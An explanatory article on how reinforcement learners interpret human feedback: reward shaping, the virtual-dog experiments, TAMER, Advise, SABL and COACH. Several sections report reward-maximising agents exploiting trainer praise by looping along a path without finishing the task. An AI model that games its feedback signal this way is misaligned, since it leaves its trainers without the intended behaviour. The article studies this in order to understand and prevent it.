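Programmers met the same problem with the bonuses they add in reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that cannot create it. The designer first gives every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might reflect how close it is to the goal. The bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then

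$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the bonus is simply the change in potential. Around a loop from $A$ to $B$ to $C$ and back to $A$, the bonuses add up to

$$[\Phi(B)-\Phi(A)] + [\Phi(C)-\Phi(B)] + [\Phi(A)-\Phi(C)] = 0$$

When the dog returns to where it started, each potential is added once and subtracted once, so the total is zero whatever numbers the designer picked. If the starting tile has a potential of 0 and the doorstep 1, the dog gains 1 by stepping forward and loses 1 by stepping back.

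The conclusion also holds with discounting. The learner gains $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on one step and loses $\Phi(s')$ on the next, and these cancel because the loss comes one step later and is discounted by $\gamma$. If the potential is zero where the task ends, only $-\Phi$ of the starting situation remains. Every way of behaving from that start therefore gets the same total bonus, so the bonus doesn't change which is best.

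With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, the dog would gain 0.9 for stepping onto the doorstep and lose 1 for stepping back. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.9 and cancels the gain, making the loop worth nothing. Entering the house from the doorstep would bring 1, which is the treat of 2 minus the doorstep's potential of 1. Going straight in would therefore be worth $0.9 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.8$, exactly what the treat alone is worth from the starting tile.

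Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to bonuses that lacked this form. The theorem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that any other kind of added bonus can make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. That exception matters in the first row of the table, where the owner's praise is not based on a potential but does no harm. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) later identified all the reward changes that are safe in a given task.

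A program can easily follow the formula. A person would have to give every situation a consistent value, penalise the learner for every step back, and give a smaller treat at the door because the doorstep already had a high potential. Ho and colleagues (2017) consider this too much to compute during live training. People might still approximate it by instinct, for instance by scolding the learner for retreating about as much as they praise it for advancing.

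### How people taught a virtual dog

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people give feedback as a reward for the learner to maximise. It used the same task as the 2019 article, a three-by-three grid in which a path runs along two sides to a house and the other four tiles are a garden to be avoided. The response scale was −1 for a mild shock, −0.5 for scolding, 0 for doing nothing, 0.5 for praise and 1 for treats.

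In the first experiment, 39 people gave feedback on 24 dogs that each took a single step. Together, the steps covered every possible move on the grid. The researchers added up each person's feedback along a six-step loop that follows the path nearly to the house and returns to the start through the garden. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people, and the average was +1.20, a little more than one serving of treats.

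Of the 39 participants, 35 said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, so they had not simply overlooked how much a dog likes praise. Ho and colleagues (2019) reanalysed the data, using answers like these to check five different loops, and again found that 36 people had produced at least one that they themselves thought a dog would find worthwhile.

The reanalysis also found two main styles of feedback. Fifteen people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, including steps away from the house, which lets a reward maximiser earn praise for moving in either direction. Neither of the two theories being tested had predicted the second style. Some of these people may have been shaping the behaviour as a trainer might, teaching the learner to stay on the path before teaching it to go to the house.

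A scale that includes both praise and a biscuit might confuse people, because praise is naturally a message and a biscuit is naturally a reinforcer. Ho and colleagues (2019) tested this with 80 new participants. Half used a purely physical scale, with a tap and a rub in place of scolding and praise, and half used a purely verbal one. Nearly the same number of people produced positive cycles on each scale, 36 of 40 on the physical one and 35 of 40 on the verbal one.

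Judging 24 unfamiliar dogs is unlike training one dog, so in the second experiment in the 2015 paper, 37 people trained a single dog over eight game days. The dog followed a script in which it improved until it performed perfectly on days six and seven, then walked the six-step loop on day eight. The total feedback for the loop averaged +0.67, lower than in the first experiment, and was positive for 24 of the 37 people.

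These participants rated the dog's ability after each day, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.93 with its true ability. The evidence that they could also judge its rate of improvement is weaker, because Ho and colleagues (2015) reported a correlation of 0.85 but the later reanalysis of the same experiment gave 0.44. Participants also gave smaller rewards for the same correct step as the days went by, though correct steps along the path still earned about 0.65 on the last day, which is more than praise.

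Tapering might eventually remove the loop, so Ho and colleagues (2019) ran a longer version with 41 people, in which the dog performed perfectly for seven days in a row. When it then walked the loop, the average total reward was only +0.19, too small to distinguish from zero. But people were still rewarding correct steps, and other loops may still have given a positive total, since the dog's script tested only one. The scripted dog also improved whatever people did, whereas a real reward maximiser could find the loop in the first few days, when rewards were high, and never reach the long run of perfect days that led people to reduce rewards.

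### Teaching learners that exploit the feedback

The third set of experiments in the 2019 article used dogs that actually learned. In each of the three experiments, 180 participants each trained one of six kinds of learner for ten game days. Four kinds maximised reward, and the other two treated feedback as a signal about which action was correct, as the SABL algorithm does. The learners took a random action one time in five in the first experiment and never in the second. The third experiment replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom by the wooden floor without stepping on a white carpet.

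In all three, only the signal-readers reliably learned to finish the task. The reward maximisers wandered along the path collecting praise.

Learners that were better at maximising reward were harder to teach. Some of the maximisers had a correct map of the grid and could plan ahead, while others learned only by trial and error. In all three experiments, people had less success teaching the planners. This counts strongly against the idea that people design their feedback for a reward maximiser, because the planners should then have been the easiest to teach.

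Participants also did not cut the rewards that caused the exploitation. In the first experiment, they gave slightly larger rewards for steps along the path to the planners than to the trial-and-error learners. They had a reason to teach better, since they were told in the instructions that their bonus depended on how well the learner performed afterwards.

### When the praise stops

A reward maximiser faces a second problem when the trainer's feedback fades. People tend to stop rewarding the things the learner now does well, and a learner that treats a lack of feedback as zero reward will gradually unlearn them, as Tong and colleagues' students did. Reducing all rewards by the same proportion would not cause this, because it does not change which behaviour is best. Ho and colleagues (2017) give this unlearning as another reason why standard algorithms do badly with human trainers. Cobot's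 users did stop rewarding things it did well, although Isbell and colleagues do not report that it unlearned M's preference for roll calls.

People often continue a behaviour after the praise for it stops. Ho and colleagues (2017) cite an experiment in which children received stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. Three months after the rewards stopped, they were still eating more of it than children who had only been offered it. This is hard to explain if the children ate the vegetable only to earn stickers. Operant theory in general can explain it more easily, since the children may have come to like the taste, which would make the vegetable itself a reinforcer. Similarly, a trained dog that walks home by the path finds its dinner there whether or not anyone praises it.

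### Whether the fault lies in the teaching

Reward maximisers can still be taught, at least in simulation. Before the live experiments, Ho and colleagues (2019) simulated 1,000 teachers for each kind of learner. One kind of teacher, which designed incentives, gave a large reward for entering the house from the path, a moderate punishment for entering the garden or walking backwards, and nothing for ordinary steps forward. It succeeded with all six kinds of learner, including the signal-readers. So a defender of the view can say that the algorithms worked and the participants taught badly.

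The participants were online workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. In one experiment, the researchers asked whether they had experience training dogs, but the article does not compare those with and without it. Professional trainers might do better. Once a professional has raised the criterion from reaching the doorstep to entering the house, the dog no longer earns a reward by looping back to the doorstep. The loop would earn rewards again if the trainer "went back to kindergarten" and rewarded reaching the doorstep for a while. This is only an inference from how trainers describe their work, since the experiments did not include any professionals.

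Better teaching may not be a complete answer, for two reasons. First, expertise does not reliably prevent the mistake. Ho and colleagues (2019) note that positive reward cycles are common even among people who understand reinforcement learning. Second, the incentive-designing teacher had an easy task. On a grid of nine tiles, a dog that wanders about will soon reach the house and discover the large reward. In longer tasks, a learner may never reach the goal this way, as with the odour trails that Tong and colleagues' students could not finish without a curriculum. The teacher then has to reward intermediate steps, which is how the loops arise.

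### Animals that lose food by their own behaviour

If people naturally teach in a way that reward maximisers exploit, it is puzzling that they manage to train dogs. Ho and colleagues (2019) think dogs, like children, can probably treat feedback as communication, and they cite evidence that dogs respond to signs of communicative intent such as eye contact, while wolves do not. But a dog could also avoid the loops simply because it gets full or because walking takes effort. In the two-tile example, an effort penalty of 0.5 per step would cancel out all the praise the dog earned by going back and forth.

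Keller and Marian Breland, the founders of Animal Behavior Enterprises, had already found that trained animals can fail to collect available food. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), they described pigs that learned to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank" for food. The pigs did this eagerly at first, but over the following weeks they slowed down and began to drop the coins, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. Making a pig hungrier did not help, and one eventually took about ten minutes to move four coins roughly six feet, which was too slow to earn enough food for the day. A raccoon that had learned to put coins in a box began rubbing them together instead, much as raccoons handle food.

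The Brelands called this change in the animal's behaviour "instinctive drift". Their article describes cases and gives few measurements, but the cases are hard to reconcile with the view that an animal simply maximises food. They also do not support the view that animals read rewards as signals, because a pig that understood what the trainer wanted would presumably have kept carrying the coins.

A defender of the reward view can reply that pigs enjoy rooting, so the pig was maximising food and rooting together. Ho and colleagues (2019) allow for this in their formal model with a term for rewards that do not come from the teacher, though they set it to zero in their experiments. If so, the trainer controls only part of what the animal is maximising and may not know what the rest is. A program usually has no other source of reward unless its designers add one, so nothing else will draw it away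 from a loop of actions that keeps earning reward.

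## The view that feedback is a fixed verdict on an action

If "good dog" means "that was the right thing to do", the dog has no reason to go back and earn the praise again. On this view, a learner should use feedback to work out what the trainer wants and then do it, whether or not more praise follows. This fits the experiments by Ho and colleagues in which people could teach the complete task only to learners that treated feedback as a signal about which action was correct.

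Giving verdicts is also easier than designing rewards. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, consider a learner that gets into trouble and then limits the damage with several good moves. If the learner maximises reward, the punishment for the original mistake has to outweigh all the praise for the recovery. A trainer who gives verdicts can mark the mistake as wrong and the later moves as right. Dancing is an even clearer case. The steps are the whole task, and the dancer may finish in the same place whichever steps they take, so feedback can hardly refer to anything except the steps.

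A designer who treats feedback as reward also has to turn words into numbers. In *Learning Something from Nothing*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues ask what value "good" should have if "ok" has a value of 1. The trainer's behaviour doesn't show whether it should be, say, 3 or 17, yet a reward maximiser may act differently depending on which value the designer chooses.

### TAMER

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built the TAMER algorithm on the idea that an attentive trainer has already thought about the consequences of an action before praising or scolding it. The program therefore doesn't need to work out the consequences again. It only needs to predict what the trainer will approve of, and it does this by repeating four steps:

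1. Add up any feedback the trainer has given since the last step, and call the total $h$.
2. If $h$ is not zero, compare it with the feedback the program had predicted for its last action, and move the prediction part of the way towards $h$.
3. Look at the new situation and predict the feedback for each available action.
4. Take the action with the highest prediction.

If $\hat H(s,a)$ is the predicted feedback for action $a$ in situation $s$, the second step in its simplest form is

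$$\hat H(s,a) \leftarrow \hat H(s,a) + \alpha\,[h - \hat H(s,a)]$$

where $\alpha$ sets how far the prediction moves. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a first praise worth 1 raises a prediction of 0 to 0.2, and a second raises it to 0.36. The predictions can stay well short of the true values, because the program behaves correctly as long as it ranks the actions in the same order as the trainer does. They also rest on general features of the situation, so praise for one placement of a Tetris piece affects the predictions for similar placements. When actions come too fast for a person to judge one by one, TAMER spreads each signal over the last few.

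On the doorstep of the two-tile path from the previous section, TAMER enters the house because it compares only the feedback for the next action, which is 2 for entering and 0 for turning back. A far-sighted dog would keep turning back to earn the praise again. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, later traced such loops, which they called "positive circuits", to far-sighted learning combined with people's tendency to give more positive feedback than negative.

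Ignoring future reward removes the incentive to loop, but it doesn't help when feedback fails to distinguish steps forward from steps back. Some of Ho and colleagues' participants rewarded any step onto the path, including steps away from the house. A TAMER agent halfway along the path would then predict equal praise for moving in either direction and might well wander.

It also relies entirely on the trainer to consider an action's future effects. Knox and Stone recognised that this could be a problem in tasks where the trainer can't see the behaviour or where its results come late, and left those tasks for future work.

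TAMER has no separate mechanism for trying new actions, though a designer can add one. If the agent does something undesirable, the trainer scolds it until the prediction for that action falls below the prediction for another, and the agent then tries the other one. This works only if the trainer recognises that the action is poor. When the trainer is silent, the program changes nothing, since they may have stopped watching or may have left satisfied.

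In Knox and Stone's experiments, nine people trained agents to play Tetris. After two practice runs, their agents cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. A comparable method that learned from the game's score peaked at 50 lines after 120 games. The best programs of the time cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games to do so and learned nothing in the first hundred. Another 19 people trained a simulated car to rock back and forth between two hills until it had enough speed to reach the top. Over 20 attempts, their agents took less total time than a standard algorithm that the researchers had carefully tuned. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the others.

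Nine years later, researchers combined TAMER with a deep neural network that learned the Atari game Bowling from screen images. According to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, the agent played better than its trainers. People can evidently recognise good play that they can't produce themselves, just as people who train dogs to find explosives can reward a skill they don't have.

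Researchers don't agree on how to classify TAMER. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies it as a method that replaces the reward, because the agent maximises predicted feedback. But the agent looks only one step ahead, so it never chooses a wrong action now to get praise later, and in practice it treats the feedback as a graded verdict on the action.

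### Policy Shaping

In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, took the idea of a verdict more literally. Their algorithm, Advise, treats each signal as a label, "right" or "wrong", that is correct with a set probability $C$. If $\Delta$ is the number of "right" labels an action has received minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is right is

$$P = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

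Before any labels arrive, the probability that the action is right is 50%. Each "right" label then multiplies the odds by $C/(1-C)$, and each "wrong" label divides them by the same factor. With $C = 0.8$, the factor is 4, so three "right" labels and one "wrong" one give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94%. With $C = 0.5$, the labels carry no information and the probability stays at 50%. A variant of the formula covers tasks in which only one action can be right, so praise for one action counts against the others.

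Unlike TAMER, Advise also learns from the task's own reward, such as a game score. It multiplies the probability it gets from the labels by the probability it gets from experience, and uses the result to choose an action. Praise doesn't count towards the total the agent tries to maximise, so the agent can't increase that total by going back for more praise.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with simulated teachers on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. When the teacher labelled every action correctly, Advise beat three methods that first converted labels into numbers. In Frogger, it scored 0.45 and the next best method scored 0.16, on a scale where zero means no better than learning without a teacher. When the teacher labelled half the actions and was right 80% of the time, Advise was still the best in Frogger but came third in Pac-Man.

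One of the three other methods added the feedback to the game's reward, which caused the familiar problem of looping. In Frogger, Griffith and colleagues had to make the added reward very small to stop the agent from looping forever. In Pac-Man, the agent went back and forth between two squares until a ghost chased it away.

Cederborg and colleagues then tested the algorithm with 26 volunteers, who watched recorded Pac-Man games and marked moves as correct or bad. A simulated teacher marked the same moves. The table shows the average score over the learner's first 1,000 games, where a win is worth 500 points.

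| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| Human volunteers | 462 | 413 |

The researchers had expected the simulated teacher to do better. It had one winning strategy and marked every departure from it as wrong, whereas people approved of several good strategies. So the volunteers seem to have used "correct" to mean "a good move" rather than "the one right move".

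### What silence means

The volunteers gave no feedback on about 30% of moves, so a learner needs a rule for handling silence. If it counts silence as zero reward, the result is ambiguous, since zero is better than a scolding but worse than praise. TAMER and Advise both ignore silence.

Many dog trainers reward correct responses with food and rarely punish, so the dog has to learn from a missing treat that it got something wrong. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) started from this practice in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*. They call such a trainer reward-focused. A punishment-focused trainer scolds mistakes and says nothing when the dog is right, so silence means the dog did well. A balanced trainer usually responds to both correct responses and mistakes, and an inactive one seldom responds to either.

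Their algorithm SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) describes a trainer with three numbers. The trainer misjudges an action with probability $\varepsilon$, stays silent after an action that seems right with probability $\mu^+$, and stays silent after one that seems wrong with probability $\mu^-$. The chance of each response is then:

| Response | If the action was right | If the action was wrong |
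|---|---|---|
| Praise | $(1-\varepsilon)(1-\mu^+)$ | $\varepsilon(1-\mu^+)$ |
| Punishment | $\varepsilon(1-\mu^-)$ | $(1-\varepsilon)(1-\mu^-)$ |
| Silence | $(1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-$ | $\varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$ |

A reward-focused trainer might have an error rate of 0.05 and stay silent after 10% of the actions that seem right and 90% of those that seem wrong. The probability of silence is then $0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.14$ after a right action and $0.05 \times 0.1 + 0.95 \times 0.9 = 0.86$ after a wrong one. Silence is therefore about six times as likely after a wrong action as after a right one.

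Suppose a dog can run in four directions, only one of which is right, and has no idea which. It runs left and the trainer says nothing. SABL multiplies the probability of each possibility by the chance of silence under it and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The probability that left is right becomes $0.14/(0.14 + 3 \times 0.86)$, or about 5%. With a different kind of trainer, the same silence leads to a very different conclusion:

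| Trainer | $\mu^+$ | $\mu^-$ | Probability that left is right, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5% |
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25% (no change) |
| Punishment-focused | 0.9 | 0.1 | 67% |

SABL must be given the trainer's strategy in advance. A second algorithm, I-SABL (Inferring SABL), estimates it during training. Once praise and punishment have shown which actions are right in some situations, I-SABL can check whether the trainer tends to be silent after right or wrong actions there, and use that to interpret silence in other situations.

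A learner that assumes the wrong training strategy can learn more slowly or fail. In simulations on a 15-by-15 grid, a SABL learner with a reward-focused trainer identified the target behaviour in about 65 steps if it assumed the correct strategy and 153 if it assumed a balanced one. If it assumed a punishment-focused trainer, it failed in most runs because it interpreted silence after each mistake as approval. I-SABL needed about 69 steps without being given the strategy.

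In these simulations, the learner used feedback to infer which goal the trainer had in mind and then planned a route to it. So a learner that reads feedback as verdicts can still plan ahead, because it plans toward the goal and uses praise only as evidence about where the goal is.

### How people used praise, punishment and silence

Loftin and colleagues had people train a virtual dog to chase rats that appeared at 12 points around the edge of the screen. For each rat, the dog ran in one of four directions, and the trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. In two studies with volunteers, 105 people completed 227 training sessions. The researchers classified each session by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the correct actions and whether the trainer responded to more than half of the incorrect ones.

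| Strategy | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Balanced | 93 |
| Reward-focused | 125 |
| Punishment-focused | 6 |
| Inactive | 3 |

Reward-focused training was the most common strategy, but the researchers recruited some of the participants from two online dog-training communities, one of them devoted to positive reinforcement. Among paid online workers training the same dog, 151 sessions were balanced and only 25 were reward-focused.

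In a study comparing SABL with two algorithms that average feedback as a number, SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, and the other two did so in 17% and 19%. Silence can't explain this result, because SABL was set to assume a balanced trainer, which makes it ignore silence, and one of the other algorithms ignored silence too. The advantage must come from other differences, such as SABL's rule of counting only the last signal for each action, which lets a trainer correct a mistake immediately. The other algorithms were also simple stand-ins for TAMER and Cobot, so the result doesn't show that SABL would outperform the originals.

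The other volunteer study is better evidence that silence is informative. It compared I-SABL with SABL, which was again set to assume a balanced trainer. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL. Most of these trainers were reward-focused, so SABL did not use much of the information they conveyed.

Several things might affect which strategy a person uses:

- **Dog-training experience.** In the larger volunteer study, people with more experience were more likely to be reward-focused, and the relationship was statistically significant. It looked weaker in the smaller study, which included only four people with no experience. Participants rated their own experience, so this isn't a comparison between professionals and lay trainers.
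- **The learner's appearance.** Replacing the dog with a robot made no significant difference, and neither did using a snake instead of an arrow.
- **The learner's reactions.** When the dog cried out after punishment, 24% of sessions were reward-focused, compared with 8% to 15% when it didn't. Loftin and colleagues conclude that such conditions do influence trainers, but the differences were not statistically significant.
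- **The task.** Peng, Loftin and colleagues, in *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, had 30 online workers teach a virtual dog to carry out commands such as "move the red bag to the blue room". Most sessions were inactive, and punishment-focused ones came next. The dog often took correct steps unprompted, so trainers had little reason to comment until it went wrong.

The last finding makes it hard to assign silence a fixed meaning by studying dog trainers. Silence usually followed a mistake in the rat-chasing task but a correct move in the multi-step task.

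The meaning of silence can also change within a session. Of the 64 sessions in the larger volunteer study that began as reward-focused, ten ended as balanced. One participant described rewarding every correct response at first, then rewarding only some of them at random, and ignoring mistakes throughout. Early on, silence from this person meant "wrong", but later it meant very little. SABL and I-SABL assume that a trainer's strategy stays the same, so neither can represent such a change.

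Telling people what their silence will mean doesn't reliably solve the problem either. When Cederborg and colleagues told volunteers that Pac-Man would treat silence as approval, the quality of their labels fell almost to the simulated teacher's level. Treating silence as approval still improved learning, even when the volunteers had been told that it would count as disapproval. This may be because the recorded moves were fairly good, since labelling every move "good" also worked better than labelling every move "bad".

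### The assumption these algorithms share

TAMER, Policy Shaping and SABL differ over numbers, labels and silence, but MacGlashan and colleagues point out that they all assume feedback doesn't depend on the agent's current policy. If $\pi^*$ is the behaviour the trainer wants and $\pi$ is the learner's current policy, the assumption for any feedback $f$ is

$$P(f \mid s, a, \pi^*, \pi) = P(f \mid s, a, \pi^*)$$

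For a given target behaviour, the feedback that an action earns does not depend on how the learner currently behaves. Zhang and colleagues call models that assume this "policy-independent". Trainers in these models can make mistakes, differ from one another and stay silent. But the assumption rules out a trainer who praises the detour around the flowerbed because the dog usually tramples the flowers, then scolds the same detour once the dog usually takes the shortest path.

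The assumption is convenient because it means feedback never goes out of date. A label from the first minute of training counts as much as one from the last, and their order doesn't matter. Advise can therefore reduce an action's whole history to the single number $\Delta$. Cederborg and colleagues could collect all their labels from recorded games before the learner had played, then use them unchanged for 1,000 games. The deep version of TAMER stores past feedback and trains on it repeatedly, which helps because a neural network needs many examples and a person gets tired. Designers can also pool labels from several trainers, even if they watched different learners, as long as everyone had the same target in mind.

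The assumption is reasonable when a trainer captures a behaviour such as sitting, but in shaping it makes good teaching look like error. Suppose an owner praises the detour eight times while the dog is learning to stay out of the flowerbed, then starts scolding the dog for taking it once the dog knows the shortest path. With $C = 0.8$, the eight praises give odds of 65,536 to 1 that the detour is right. Advise then needs eight scoldings to return to even odds, and it counts half of the sixteen signals as the owner's mistakes.

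Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that the assumption was false. They expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved, so they recommended learning methods that could adapt to changing feedback. TAMER's gradual updates do this to some extent. With $\alpha = 0.2$, eight praises raise the prediction for the detour to 0.83, and three scoldings then bring it below zero. But animal trainers usually raise the criterion by withholding food, not by scolding. TAMER makes no update when the trainer is silent, so its prediction for the detour would stay at 0.83.

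## The view that feedback compares an action with current behaviour

If feedback compares an action with what the dog usually does, an owner can be right to praise the dog for going around a flowerbed and later right to scold it for the same detour, because the dog's usual behaviour may have improved in between.

MacGlashan and colleagues use animal training to argue for this view. They note that trainers who study behaviour analysis, the science of changing behaviour through its consequences, learn to adjust their feedback to the learner's progress. They then tested whether online participants do the same, and designed an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for this kind of feedback.

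### Three strategies from animal training

The argument rests on three strategies, including diminishing returns and differential feedback. Diminishing returns means praising a good action less and less as the learner adopts it. This saves effort and removes the need for a separate training period, since the trainer can give less feedback as the dog improves. Differential feedback means matching the size of the signal to the size of the improvement or deterioration, so that the learner can tell which changes matter most.

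Policy shaping (here the strategy, not the algorithm) means praising a suboptimal action if it is better than the learner's current behaviour, then punishing the same action once the learner has improved. MacGlashan and colleagues value this strategy because it gives the learner a direction for improvement at every stage, even when there are too many possible behaviours to try. Trainers who work with food rarely follow it exactly, since they usually withhold the reward instead of punishing.

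All three strategies follow from the advantage, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. In the running example, the bad, alright and good routes have values of 0, 6 and 10. If a dog always takes the same route, its state value equals that route's value.

| Dog's usual route | State value | Advantage of the alright route |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 | 6 − 0 = +6 |
| Alright | 6 | 6 − 6 = 0 |
| Good | 10 | 6 − 10 = −4 |

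The change from +6 to −4 is policy shaping. The formula also gives differential feedback, since a dog that usually takes the bad route would get +10 for the good route and +6 for the alright one. It gives diminishing returns too. Suppose a dog takes the good route with probability $p$ and the bad route otherwise. The state value is $10p$, so the advantage of the good route is $10(1-p)$. This is 8 if the dog takes the good route on one walk in five, and 1 if it takes it on nine walks in ten.

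When $p$ reaches 1, the good route has an advantage of zero and every other route has a negative one. An owner who followed the formula exactly would therefore never praise a fully trained dog. People don't seem to withhold praise completely. In the experiments by Ho and colleagues, participants gave smaller rewards as a scripted dog improved, but did not stop rewarding it.

### The virtual-dog experiment

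A decline in praise is weak evidence for policy dependence, because a tired trainer also praises less. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore looked for people praising an action by one dog and punishing the same action by another, which tiredness could not explain.

They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. They told participants that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them an example of each. After every step, participants gave feedback on the scale from shock to treats, here a slider from −50 to 50 with "do nothing" at zero.

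Each participant watched three walks. On the first two, the dog took the bad, alright or good route, depending on the participant's group. On the third, every dog took the alright route, whatever feedback it had received. The researchers compared the groups' responses to the first step of this third walk. If people judge an action without regard to the dog's earlier behaviour, those responses should be the same in all three groups.

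| First two walks | Advantage in the running example | Mean feedback | Median feedback | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +6 | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | 0 | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −4 | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People who had watched bad walks responded differently from each of the other two groups ($p < 0.01$ for both). The step was identical and only the dog's history had changed, so this is direct evidence against the assumption shared by TAMER, Policy Shaping and SABL.

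The evidence that people praised the improved dog is weaker. The mean of +9.8 was significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level, but would not have been in a two-sided one. The median was +24, so a typical participant gave clear praise, and a minority must have punished the step heavily enough to pull the mean down. Those people may have been judging the step by a fixed standard, since the detour was not the fastest route and speed was part of the task.

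The paper does not state how many people took part, but its test statistics suggest a small sample of roughly 15 to 20 in each group. The researchers had also told participants how good the dog was, which may have encouraged them to judge it against its past behaviour. An ordinary owner would have to notice the dog's habits unprompted.

### A dog that does not improve

The advantage matches the change in the sign of the feedback, but not the feedback given to the middle group. A dog that takes the alright route for the third time is doing exactly as well as usual, so its advantage is zero, yet people gave it clearly negative feedback. On average, this feedback was more negative than the feedback for the good dog that had got worse, although the difference was not statistically significant.

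Impatience is one possible explanation. By the third walk, many participants had probably scolded the dog for two detours and seen no effect. They may have been comparing the dog with what it ought to manage by now rather than with what it usually did. Suppose an owner expects every dog that isn't already good to have moved up one level by the third walk. The standards are then 6, 10 and 10, and the alright route scores 0, −4 and −4. These scores fit the two groups with negative feedback, which were indistinguishable in the experiment, but they predict no praise for the improved dog. An owner who expected less than a full level of progress would still praise it.

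People may also judge an action both by a fixed standard and by comparison with the dog's past behaviour. The detour would then be wrong for every dog, but a dog that used to trample the flowers would get credit for improving. This explains the results at least as well as the advantage does. It would also explain why people responded similarly when the good dog lapsed and when the alright dog failed to improve.

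The survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes policy dependence more loosely, as dependence on the quality of the behaviour that people have previously observed. That is closer to what the experiment measured. The experiment showed that previously observed behaviour affects people's feedback, but the advantage is only one way to describe that effect.

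### How COACH learns

COACH is a simplified version of a standard actor-critic algorithm. In the standard version, the "actor" is the policy, and the "critic" is a second component that estimates how much reward the agent can expect from each situation. After each step, the critic calculates

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

The temporal-difference error $\delta$ is the reward just received plus the value of the new situation, minus the value of the old one. If $\delta$ is positive, the step went better than expected, and the actor makes that action more likely. When the critic's estimates are accurate, the average of $\delta$ for an action equals the action's advantage.

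MacGlashan and colleagues reasoned that a trainer whose feedback equals the advantage is already doing the critic's job. COACH therefore has no critic and puts the person's feedback $f$ in the place of $\delta$:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}\,f$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy, and $\alpha$ sets how far they move. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)$ is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. The agent updates common actions more often than rare ones because it takes them more often, and dividing by $\pi(s,a)$ compensates for this.

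Take the dog from the opening section, whose mixed habits gave the alright route an advantage of 2.2. Suppose that each route has a preference $\theta$ and that the dog chooses routes with probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$. It takes the alright route, and the owner gives feedback equal to that advantage. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the preferences change as follows:

| Route | Change in preference | Probability before | Probability after |
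|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | $-0.1 \times 2.2 \times 0.5 = -0.110$ | 50% | 45% |
| Alright | $+0.1 \times 2.2 \times (1 - 0.3) = +0.154$ | 30% | 35% |
| Good | $-0.1 \times 2.2 \times 0.2 = -0.044$ | 20% | 19% |

The good route becomes slightly less likely for now. But the next time the dog tries it, the advantage will be about 5.9, so the owner's feedback will have a much larger effect.

If the trainer is silent, the feedback $f$ is zero and the agent's behaviour does not change. The trainer can therefore stop praising a trained dog without causing the unlearning that affects reward maximisers. A trainer who never punishes can still raise the criterion, because each reward for a better response makes the alternatives less likely.

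### What the convergence result assumes

The word "convergent" in the algorithm's name refers to an existing theorem about policy gradients. Suppose the trainer's average feedback for an action is

$$\mathbb{E}[f] = Q^\pi(s,a) - v(s)$$

where $v(s)$ can be any number that is the same for every action in situation $s$. COACH's updates then improve the policy on average, until it reaches a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change would improve. Feedback equal to the advantage is the case where $v(s)$ is the state value.

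Because $v(s)$ can be anything, feedback can differ from the advantage in some ways without doing harm in theory. If the impatient owner of an alright dog gives feedback that is 5 points too low whichever route the dog takes, the alright route gets −5 instead of 0, and the good route gets −1 instead of +4. The updates still favour the good route on average, because −1 discourages it less than −5 discourages the alright one. The same reasoning applies to an overly generous owner who keeps praising a perfect dog.

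The theorem does not cover a bias that varies with the action, such as extra harshness toward the detour. The virtual-dog experiment can't show which kind of bias people have, because it recorded the key response to only one route. A version that also varied the route on the last walk could show this.

The trainer also has to know the learner's policy. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that exact feedback would require the trainer to "peer inside" the learner, and that in practice people estimate the policy by watching. Participants could judge a scripted dog's ability well on a grid of nine tiles, but a complex robot is harder to judge. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have studied how agents learn from feedback more than whether users can tell that their feedback has improved a policy.

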